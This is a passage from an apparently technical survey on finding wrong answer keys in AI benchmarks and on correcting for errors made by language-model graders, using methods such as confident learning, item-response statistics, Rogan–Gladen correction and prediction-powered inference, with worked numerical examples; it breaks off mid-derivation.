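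One method that takes little work is to find questions that appear more than once and check whether their official answers agree. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) did this with questions from exams that often reuse old ones. It found 31,312 groups of duplicates. The answers appeared to conflict in 27 groups, but only two of these conflicts were real. Most of the others came from missing figures or from differences in spacing and punctuation. The check had to compare the text of the answers, because the options change order between exams. Comparing option letters in another dataset produced 322 apparent conflicts, and only one was real. This method can't detect a wrong answer that the examiners repeated every time.

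### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding label errors in classification datasets, using the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities for every item. A model trained on an item's label might simply repeat it, so the auditor splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, uses it to predict the part left out, and repeats this until every item has a prediction.

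The method then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives that class on items with that label. If an item has a different label but its probability for the class reaches the threshold, the method counts it as a probable member of the class. If the item reaches the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable one.

Suppose the model gives "dog" an average probability of 0.90 on images labelled "dog", and "cat" an average of 0.60 on images labelled "cat". These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. An image labelled "dog" to which the model gives a 0.65 probability of "cat" counts as a probable cat, because 0.65 is above the cat threshold. An image labelled "cat" with a 0.80 probability of "dog" does not count as a probable dog, because 0.80 is below the dog threshold. Taking the most probable class would flag both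 images. The thresholds allow for a model that is overconfident about some classes.

These counts give an estimate of the share of labels that are wrong, ρ. In their later audit of ten test sets, Northcutt and colleagues ranked the n items in each set by how far the probability of the recorded label fell below that of the best alternative, and flagged the worst ρ × n. Crowd workers then reviewed the flags. Results for five of the sets were:

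| Test set | Flags reviewed | Confirmed as wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Precision averaged 51 percent across all ten sets. False alarms included a correctly labelled close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

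Recall was lower, at least on ImageNet. Experts found problems with 41 percent of the flagged images they reviewed and 16 percent of the unflagged ones. Since the method had flagged only 11 percent of the images, these rates imply that it missed about three quarters of the problem images.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on an item's true class. The assumption is often reasonable, since people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the broader label "projectile". But the method misses systematic mistakes that the model has learned from the labels, because the model then gives the wrong label a high probability.

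### Response patterns across many models

Many benchmarks for language models have no fixed set of classes, but their builders can usually collect the results of many models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from educational testing that needs only a table of which models passed which questions. If strong models miss a question that weak models pass, the question or its answer key may be faulty.

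The item-total correlation is the correlation, across models, between passing a question and the overall score. Suppose five models have overall scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent. If the three best models pass a question and the other two fail, the correlation is 0.87. If the two best fail and the other three pass, it is −0.87, and an expert should look at the question.

Two other statistics compare questions with one another. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely the skills behind two questions are related, assuming that a pass on each question means some continuous skill exceeds a threshold. Truong and colleagues average this correlation over all pairs that include a given question. The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the total expected by chance.

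None of these statistics should be negative if a model's total score contains all the information its results give about its ability. Under that assumption, and if results on different questions are independent once ability is fixed, the probability that a model passes a question is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model. The probability of passing rises with ability on every question, so a model that passes one question is more likely to pass any other.

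Experts reviewed the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share of faulty questions in any benchmark's 50 was 84 percent. Faults included ambiguous questions and grading mistakes as well as wrong keys. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices with two decimal places. In a Thai exam, software that read the scanned pages had mistaken the numeral seven for a three, which removed the correct option. The expert who reviewed GSM8K also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed.

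For this method, Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training provide little independent evidence. A sound question can have a negative correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. The method cannot flag a question that every model fails, because a correlation can't be calculated when the scores don't vary.

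### Agreement among models against the key

If every model gives the same answer to a question and the answer key disagrees, the key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this rule on MMLU in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

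The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the other. Even if the key was right in all six unresolved cases, the precision would still be 91 percent. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect American net exports and GDP. According to the key, both would fall. All 12 models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

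MMLU-Redux, the expert review by Gema and colleagues, had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions. All 12 models gave the same answer against the original key on only 34 of these, so the rule missed the other 51, or 60 percent. On each of those 51, either at least one model gave the answer in the original key or the models disagreed among themselves. Adding models can therefore lower recall but never raise it, since a single model that has memorised a wrong key is enough to stop the rule from flagging it.

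The high precision may not carry over to weaker models or harder questions. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, applied a similar rule to MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, using three models, two of them small open ones. On 134 questions, or 8.9 percent, every readable answer was the same and differed from the key. They call these questions candidates for human review, because their models often made the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 26 to 27 percent after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of the overlap may come from faulty keys, since two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake when the key is wrong.

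A calculation shows how much the precision depends on shared mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and compare a strong panel of models with a weaker one:

| | Strong panel | Weaker panel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys flagged (of 30) | 12 | 6 |
| Sound keys flagged because all models share a mistake (of 970) | 1 | 50 |
| Precision | 92% | 11% |
| Recall | 40% | 20% |

The weaker panel flags more than four times as many questions but finds half as many wrong keys. An auditor should therefore review a sample of the flagged questions before relying on a panel's agreement, and should never correct keys automatically.

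Models from different developers can share mistakes too. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash made 78 percent of the errors that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made on one set of questions, when 29 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers from language models all agreed. The unanimous answer differed from the answer key on 13 to 22 percent of these questions in three benchmarks, and on 79 percent in MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark. Errors in the keys probably account for some of these differences.

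The same study tested whether having models reconsider the answers they agreed on could separate the correct ones from the wrong ones. When given retrieved evidence against an agreed answer, the models abandoned 14 to 27 percent of the wrong answers and 3 to 6 percent of the correct ones. Merely instructing the models to argue the other side changed none of 746 agreed answers.

Degtiarev's team also looked for questions that do not need their image by running the models again without the images. Accuracy was the same on 303 questions, or 20.2 percent. Most of these ties could be due to chance, since shuffling the text-only results between questions still gave 17.0 percent. On 164 of the 303, every model was wrong both with and without the image. The excess over chance was small, about 3 percentage points, and was concentrated in mathematics and science, where a model may be able to answer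 from general knowledge. The possible label errors were most common in questions about perception. Someone who used only one of the two checks would have missed most of the possible problems found with the other.

### Language models as validators

An auditor can also ask a language model directly whether an item is valid. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions in GSM8K, along with the answer key and some models' answers. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and o1 identified them with 98 percent precision. But 93 percent of the invalid questions had grading faults, such as a program that rejected "15.0" because the key was "15". The test is therefore weak evidence about whether o1 can recognise a wrong key.

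Tang and Qu (2026) ran a more demanding test in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Programs or templates often generate the pairs, and native speakers do not always prefer the sentence the benchmark's builder intended as acceptable.

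Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgements each, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French with 12 each. They treated a label as unsupported if no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which happened for 19 English and 112 French pairs. An unsupported label is not always wrong, since speakers of different dialects may disagree. Three language models then chose the better sentence in each pair. The results for English were:

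| Validator | Agreement with the human majority | Unsupported labels found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Language models (range of three) | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, but found less than half as many unsupported labels as one person did. Because few labels are unsupported, a validator that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 95 percent of the time and find no unsupported labels. The English recall figures are imprecise because they rest on only 19 pairs.

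When the researchers asked the models to rate each sentence separately, the models found 38 to 52 percent of the unsupported English labels but also raised many more false alarms. Across the two languages, they flagged between 5 and 23 percent of the pairs on which at least three quarters of the judges had chosen the intended sentence.

These false alarms tended to fall on pairs that other models also got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on pairs whose labels people supported, using the ratings of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the main filter. The models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. In one French pair, 11 of 12 judges preferred a sentence with the word *copinages* to one with *plugs*. Six of the seven validation methods flagged the pair, and only two of the ten models passed it.

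Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged would raise the models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had unsupported labels, and left 27 pairs with unsupported labels in place. The ranking of the ten models barely changed. The flagged pairs were also harder when the researchers repeated the test on Dutch sentences, with every step fixed in advance. Filtering by a language model thus removed many sound questions that other language models get wrong, and made the models look closer to human judgement than they were.

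### The bias of one-sided audits

Auditors often review only the questions that a strong model fails, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, because many of those are faulty. Correcting the answer keys for those questions can raise that model's score but never lower it, because nobody reviews the questions it passed by matching a wrong key.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 60 wrong keys, and reviewers correct every wrong key among the questions that a model failed:

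| Key and model's answer | Questions | Original result | After the audit | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key, model right | 846 | Pass | Pass | Right |
| Sound key, model wrong | 94 | Fail | Fail | Wrong |
| Wrong key, model right | 45 | Fail | Pass | Right |
| Wrong key, model gives the same wrong answer | 9 | Pass | Pass | Wrong |
| Wrong key, model gives another wrong answer | 6 | Fail | Fail | Wrong |
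| Score | 1,000 | 85.5% | 90.0% | 89.1% |

The original score was too low, and the new one is too high. After a perfect audit of this kind, measured accuracy equals a + s, where a is the model's true accuracy and s is the share of questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. The new score is closer to the true accuracy in this example, but if a model has learned many of the reference's mistakes, the new score can be further from it than the original was.

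One-sided audits can also make a comparison between models worse. In the earlier example of 100 items with 10 wrong references, Model B scored 96 percent and Model A 87, although A was better. If reviewers checked only B's failures, they would correct two references. B would then score 98 percent and A 89, so the worse model would keep its 9-point lead. Reviewing A's failures as well would reveal all ten errors. An auditor who reviews every question that at least one model failed will miss only the wrong references that all the models match. There may still be many of these if all the models learned from the same source.

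Response-pattern methods reduce the problem because they can flag a question that weak models pass and strong models fail. If every model passes a question, these methods cannot flag it, and neither can a rule that flags questions where models agree on an answer different from the key.

### Blind review with a random control sample

An auditor can measure what a shortlist misses by adding a random sample of the remaining items to the review. The auditor mixes these controls with the flagged items and does not tell the reviewers which are which. The reviewers work out their own answers before comparing them with the key, and do not see the models' answers. A reviewer who knew that every item was suspect, or that 12 models disagreed with the key, might be too ready to find a fault. Nananukul and Kejriwal used this design in their audit of medical answer keys, although their reviewers were language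 models.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items and a method flags 500, of which reviewers confirm 300 as wrong. The reviewers also check 300 random items from the other 9,500 and find 6 errors, or 2 percent. This implies about 190 errors among the unflagged items and 490 in total, so the method's recall was about 61 percent. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 6 errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 70 to 410.

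The sample has to be larger still if errors are rare. When reviewers find no errors in n random items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Sixty clean controls, the number in the medical audit, are compatible with an error rate of nearly 5 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 clean controls. To check for wrong keys that models match, reviewers should draw the controls from the questions that the models passed.

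Controls can also reveal how often reviewers reject sound items. If reviewers find fault with many controls, a second group of experts can examine the rejected ones without knowing the first group's conclusions. In the review of ImageNet, at least two experts judged each image. They agreed on 77 percent of the images and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The experts averaged 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers.

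## Language models as graders and how to correct for their errors

Even when an answer key has no errors, a program that checks free-text answers for an exact match may reject a correct one, as happened with "15.0" in GSM8K. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model, called a model grader, to decide whether an output is correct or good. A model grader can mark thousands of answers quickly, but its mistakes can change scores and rankings. Evaluators can correct for some of these mistakes if people label a small share of the same answers.

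### Three common set-ups

The grader may receive the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't have to solve the problem, but it will usually repeat any mistake in the reference answer.

A grader can also score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short answers to science questions on five criteria, such as whether the answer covered the required concepts. Each model scored every answer three times. The averaged scores were highly consistent, with reliability between 0.977 and 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when Zhao and Li converted the scores to right or wrong, the results matched the official labels only 83 to 84.5 percent of the time. The published figures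 imply that about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a grader that marked every answer wrong would have matched about 75 percent of the labels.

A grader can also choose the better of two answers, which suits tasks with no reference answer, such as drafting a letter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to establish model grading, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the evaluator changes the grader.

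The order of the two answers can also affect which one the grader chooses. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured whichever answer came second. Evaluators can detect this by running each comparison in both orders. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for longer answers, and found that even strong graders such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

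Worked examples in a grader's instructions can make the grader more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a grader passed more answers when most of its examples ended in "yes", but examples that mostly ended in "no" did not make it stricter by as much. The extra passes did not improve its agreement with people. Across the tests, kappa between the grader and people ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the people themselves.

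### Omni-MATH-2 and the choice of grader

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing the grader can alter a benchmark's results. They first cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 (14.6 percent) and tagged 247 (5.6 percent) as unsuitable for grading against a short final answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 asked for a proof, 61 came with an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were unusable, for example because they were empty or contained their own solution.

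One of the unusable problems asked for the smallest positive integer that did not appear in any problem at a 2023 contest. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the expected answer, 22, without being given the contest papers, which suggests that the problem was in its training data.

The cleaned dataset is called Omni-MATH-2. Five models answered the 4,181 untagged problems, and two graders compared their answers with the key. The graders were Omni-Judge, a small open model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained to grade answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

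| Model | Accuracy by Omni-Judge | Accuracy by GPT-5 mini | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | +5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | +4.4 |

Changing the grader from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place, just behind GPT-5, to first, with a 3-point lead. The graders differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and Kimi 3.9 points higher.

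Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Fourteen of the 100 involved a faulty problem or reference answer. When such dataset errors are excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 percent of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected the equal expression (3 + √93)/6.

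The 96.4 percent is a share of disagreements, not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. The graders gave the same verdict on about 92 percent of GPT-5's answers, and the audit could not reveal mistakes they shared. The audit also shows that a total score reveals little about a grader. The two graders' scores for GPT-5 differed by about 44 answers, so most of the 338 disagreements must have cancelled out. Omni-Judge evidently rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

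Using a better grader did not compensate for a bad reference. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the complete answer, and GPT-5 mini rejected it because it had been instructed to treat the reference answer as correct. GPT-5 also correctly replied that 28 of the image problems lacked necessary information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

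### What graders verify

A grader may rely on supporting material in the same way. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an outdated document. It used 48 internet technical standards that newer standards had replaced. The grader saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, and had to infer that the newer one replaced the older.

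In some tests the grader also received a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, all four graders caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the outdated standards as still in force. The table gives the number of those 24 that each grader caught:

| Grader | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
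|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

When given the record, all four graders missed citations that they had caught without it, mostly without reporting any problem. Trusting an official-looking record is defensible, and a correct entry prevented false alarms. Without the record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. It flagged none with the record, and 8 again with the record and the warning. Testing a grader only with complete records therefore reveals little about how it performs when a record has gaps.

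Shah and colleagues had first tried a harder subject, Indian regulations on rooftop solar power, where they had no official record to use as a reference. With AI help, they built an answer key for 60 made-up applications. Two of the researchers labelled the cases without seeing the key, and a third settled their disagreements. The key differed from the researchers' final labels on 18 of the 60 cases, 13 on whether to approve the application and 5 on the stage at which a rejected application failed.

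In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the key usually reflected one clause but not another that also mattered. For example, it listed an application as approved because it met a rule on transformer capacity, although it failed an eligibility rule in a later regulation. The researchers dropped the 18 cases and based none of their main findings on the solar study. The study's human labels are also uncertain, because none of the labellers was a legal professional and the two agreed on the decision in only 80 percent of the cases they both labelled.

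### Measurement error from the choice of grader and prompt

Evaluators usually report a margin of error that reflects only the number of test items. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this margin leaves out much of the uncertainty, because another reasonable grader or prompt would have produced a different score.

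Suppose the choice of 400 items gives a score a typical random error of 2 points, and scores from different graders have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two sources are independent, their squares add:

| Design | Error from items | Error from graders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one grader | 2.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,600 items, one grader | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 400 items, average of three graders | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

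An evaluator who ignores the choice of grader would report an error of 1 point for the second design, when the actual error is 3.2 points. Adding items makes the understatement worse, because the reported error shrinks while the error from the grader stays the same.

Messing measured sources of variance in graders' scores on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. The choice among three graders accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and differences in how they reacted to particular items accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5 percent by itself, but its differing effects on the graders accounted for a further 12.4 percent. In this study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

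Messing projects that using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Also repeating every call eight times and using five prompts instead of three would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5 percent. The corrected intervals are meant for conclusions that should hold for other graders, and they are too wide if the evaluator cares only about one fixed panel. As with votes among human raters, averaging does not remove mistakes that all the graders share.

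### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To apply it to a grader, an evaluator first uses a trusted sample to measure two rates. Sensitivity, s, is the share of right answers that the grader passes. Specificity, c, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model's true accuracy is a, the grader's pass rate q combines the right answers it passes with the wrong answers it fails to catch:

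q = a × s + (1 − a)(1 − c)

Solving for a gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

a = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose s is 0.95, c is 0.70 and the grader passes 60 percent of a model's answers. The estimated share of right answers is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46 percent. To check this, take 1,000 answers, of which 462 are right and 538 are wrong. The grader passes 95 percent of the right ones, about 439, and 30 percent of the wrong ones, about 161. The total is 600, or 60 percent of the answers.

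The raw pass rate was 14 points too high here, but it can also be too low. The same grader would pass 92 percent of the answers from a model whose true accuracy is 95 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction when true accuracy equals (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), which is 86 percent for this grader. Its raw scores are therefore too high for models below 86 percent accuracy and too low for models above it.

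Errors in the measured values of s and c carry over into the estimate. If the trusted sample has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95 percent confidence interval around 46 percent is about ±8 points, even if the grader marks an unlimited number of other answers. Most of that uncertainty comes from c, so labelling more wrong answers would narrow the interval more than labelling more right ones. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how many of each to label.

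The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In a pilot for Shah and colleagues' study, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of 48 citations that had been current on the date in question. Its c was 0.88 and its s was 0.10, so J was about −0.02, and no correction could recover a useful estimate from its verdicts.

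A small J magnifies every error in the other figures, because the formula divides by it. With few labels, the estimate can even be impossible, such as a negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often film recommendations named something outside the catalogue. It estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The formula couldn't correct for these misses, because it can't give a defect rate above zero when nothing is flagged.

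The correction is more useful when the grader is good and the trusted sample is reasonably large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these two accuracy rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, and stated that they assumed the rates were constant across all of them.

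### When the grader treats two models differently

Evaluators who compare several models may want to measure s and c once and use them for every model. This saves labels, but it assumes that s and c are the same for every model. If one model's wrong answers are more persuasive than another's, the grader will have a lower specificity for that model.

Suppose two models are both right 70 percent of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Its specificity is 0.80 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B, but the evaluator uses the average, 0.65, for both models:

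| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Raw pass rate | 72.5% | 81.5% | 9 |
| Corrected with the shared rates | 62.5% | 77.5% | 15 |

The raw scores show a gap that does not exist, and the correction enlarges it by dividing it by J (0.60). Labelling more answers from the same mix of models would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

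Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in practice on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Google's Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
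|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared rates, the correction put the worse model 33 points ahead, and the true lead was well outside the interval. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave a similarly wrong result of −21.8. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only the last method identified the better model, though its interval still missed the true lead.

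Fiedler recommends that evaluators report s, c and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and check whether J differs between models. Shared rates can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other.

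### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the grader's average error directly, without estimating s and c. The evaluator averages the grader's scores on many answers from one model. People also score a random sample of that model's answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between the human and grader scores on the sample:

estimate = average grader score + average (human score − grader score) on the trusted sample

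Suppose the grader passes 70 percent of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 200 answers with trusted human grades, people pass 124 and the grader passes 144. The average difference is (124 − 144) / 200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 70 − 10 = 60 percent.

The width of the interval depends on two sources of variation:

variance = (variance of grader scores) / N + (variance of human − grader differences) / n

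N is the number of answers that only the grader scores, and n is the size of the trusted sample. N is usually large, so the second term matters most. It depends on how often people and the grader disagree. Suppose in this example the grader passed 25 answers that people failed, and failed 5 that people passed. The variance of the differences is then 0.14, and the 95 percent interval is ±5.3 points. Grading a million answers would narrow the interval only to ±5.2, but doubling the trusted sample to 400 would narrow it to about ±3.8.

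If the two had disagreed on 60 answers instead of 30, with the same average difference, the interval would be ±7.5 points. That is wider than the ±6.7 the evaluator would get by ignoring the grader and using the 200 human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader less weight when its scores are less informative. The results for the original example, with 30 disagreements, are:

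| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 70% | ±0.9 points, around a biased figure |
| Human labels alone | 62% | ±6.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.3 |
| With the best weight for the grader (0.72) | 60.6% | ±5.0 |

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with human-verified answers for only 5 percent of the items. The rankings correlated at 0.77 with the true ones, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 89 percent of the time.

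The trusted sample must represent the answers that the evaluator wants to score. If people label only the easy questions, the measured difference may not apply to the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can stay unbiased when the share of right answers in the trusted sample differs from the share in the answers being scored, as long as s and c are the same in both. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the weighted form of prediction-powered inference more precise than Rogan–Gladen for right-or-wrong scores. An evaluator who can label a random sample for each model will therefore usually do better with the weighted form.

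Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so at best they recover the score human raters would have given. Blind labelling matters here too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it and made the grader look more accurate.

### A limit on how many human labels a grader can save

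Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels such methods could save. They proved that the best possible saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the human and grader scores. With unlimited grader scores, n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. In the example above, ρ is 0.68, so the 200 labels could be worth at most about 370.

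Their main result is that a grader no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. An evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, however many answers the grader scores.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader also gets 900 of its 1,000 verdicts right. In the best case, the grader catches all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The correlation is then 0.67, and the labels are worth 1.8 times as many. If the grader instead passes 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, the correlation falls to 0.44 and the factor to about 1.25. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and a grader that makes just as many can't identify them reliably.

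In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench (a set of open-ended questions), Dorner and colleagues usually found savings smaller than the limit. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time graded much weaker ones.

A grader that usually agrees with people can still rank models incorrectly. If it agrees with people on 90 percent of each model's answers, its errors could raise one model's score by 10 points and lower another's by 10. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can be sure of the order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 20 points.

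Using a grader's own answers as the answer key can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models also answer those 80 correctly. One model gets 85 right in total and the other gets 95. Against the grader's answers, the first scores 95 percent because it repeats 15 of the grader's 20 mistakes, and the second scores 85 percent because it repeats only 5.

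The limit of two assumes that each answer is scored as right or wrong, that people label a random sample of the model's answers, and that the method must give an unbiased estimate whatever pattern the grader's mistakes follow. A slightly weaker limit holds when the grader scores on a continuous scale. The result doesn't rule out larger savings when the grader is more accurate than the model, which can happen when the grader has a reliable answer key for a problem the model must solve unaided. Reusing one set of Rogan–Gladen rates for many models can also save more labels, but this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for each model, which was false in Fiedler's biology test.

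Lee and colleagues later identified conditions under which estimates that use a grader are more precise than estimates from human labels alone. This is compatible with Dorner and colleagues' limit, which also allows a grader to improve precision. But when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, the improvement is at most what doubling the number of human labels would give.

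## Estimating accuracy from agreement among imperfect judges

The corrections for a grader's errors all need a trusted sample. An evaluator without one can still count how often each pair of judges agrees. If the judges make their mistakes independently, those counts can be enough to estimate each judge's accuracy.

Take three judges, A, B and C, who give yes-or-no labels to the same scans and are each as accurate on positive scans as on negative ones. For a judge with accuracy a, let d = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two judges err independently and agree on a share g of the scans, then

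2g − 1 = d₁ × d₂

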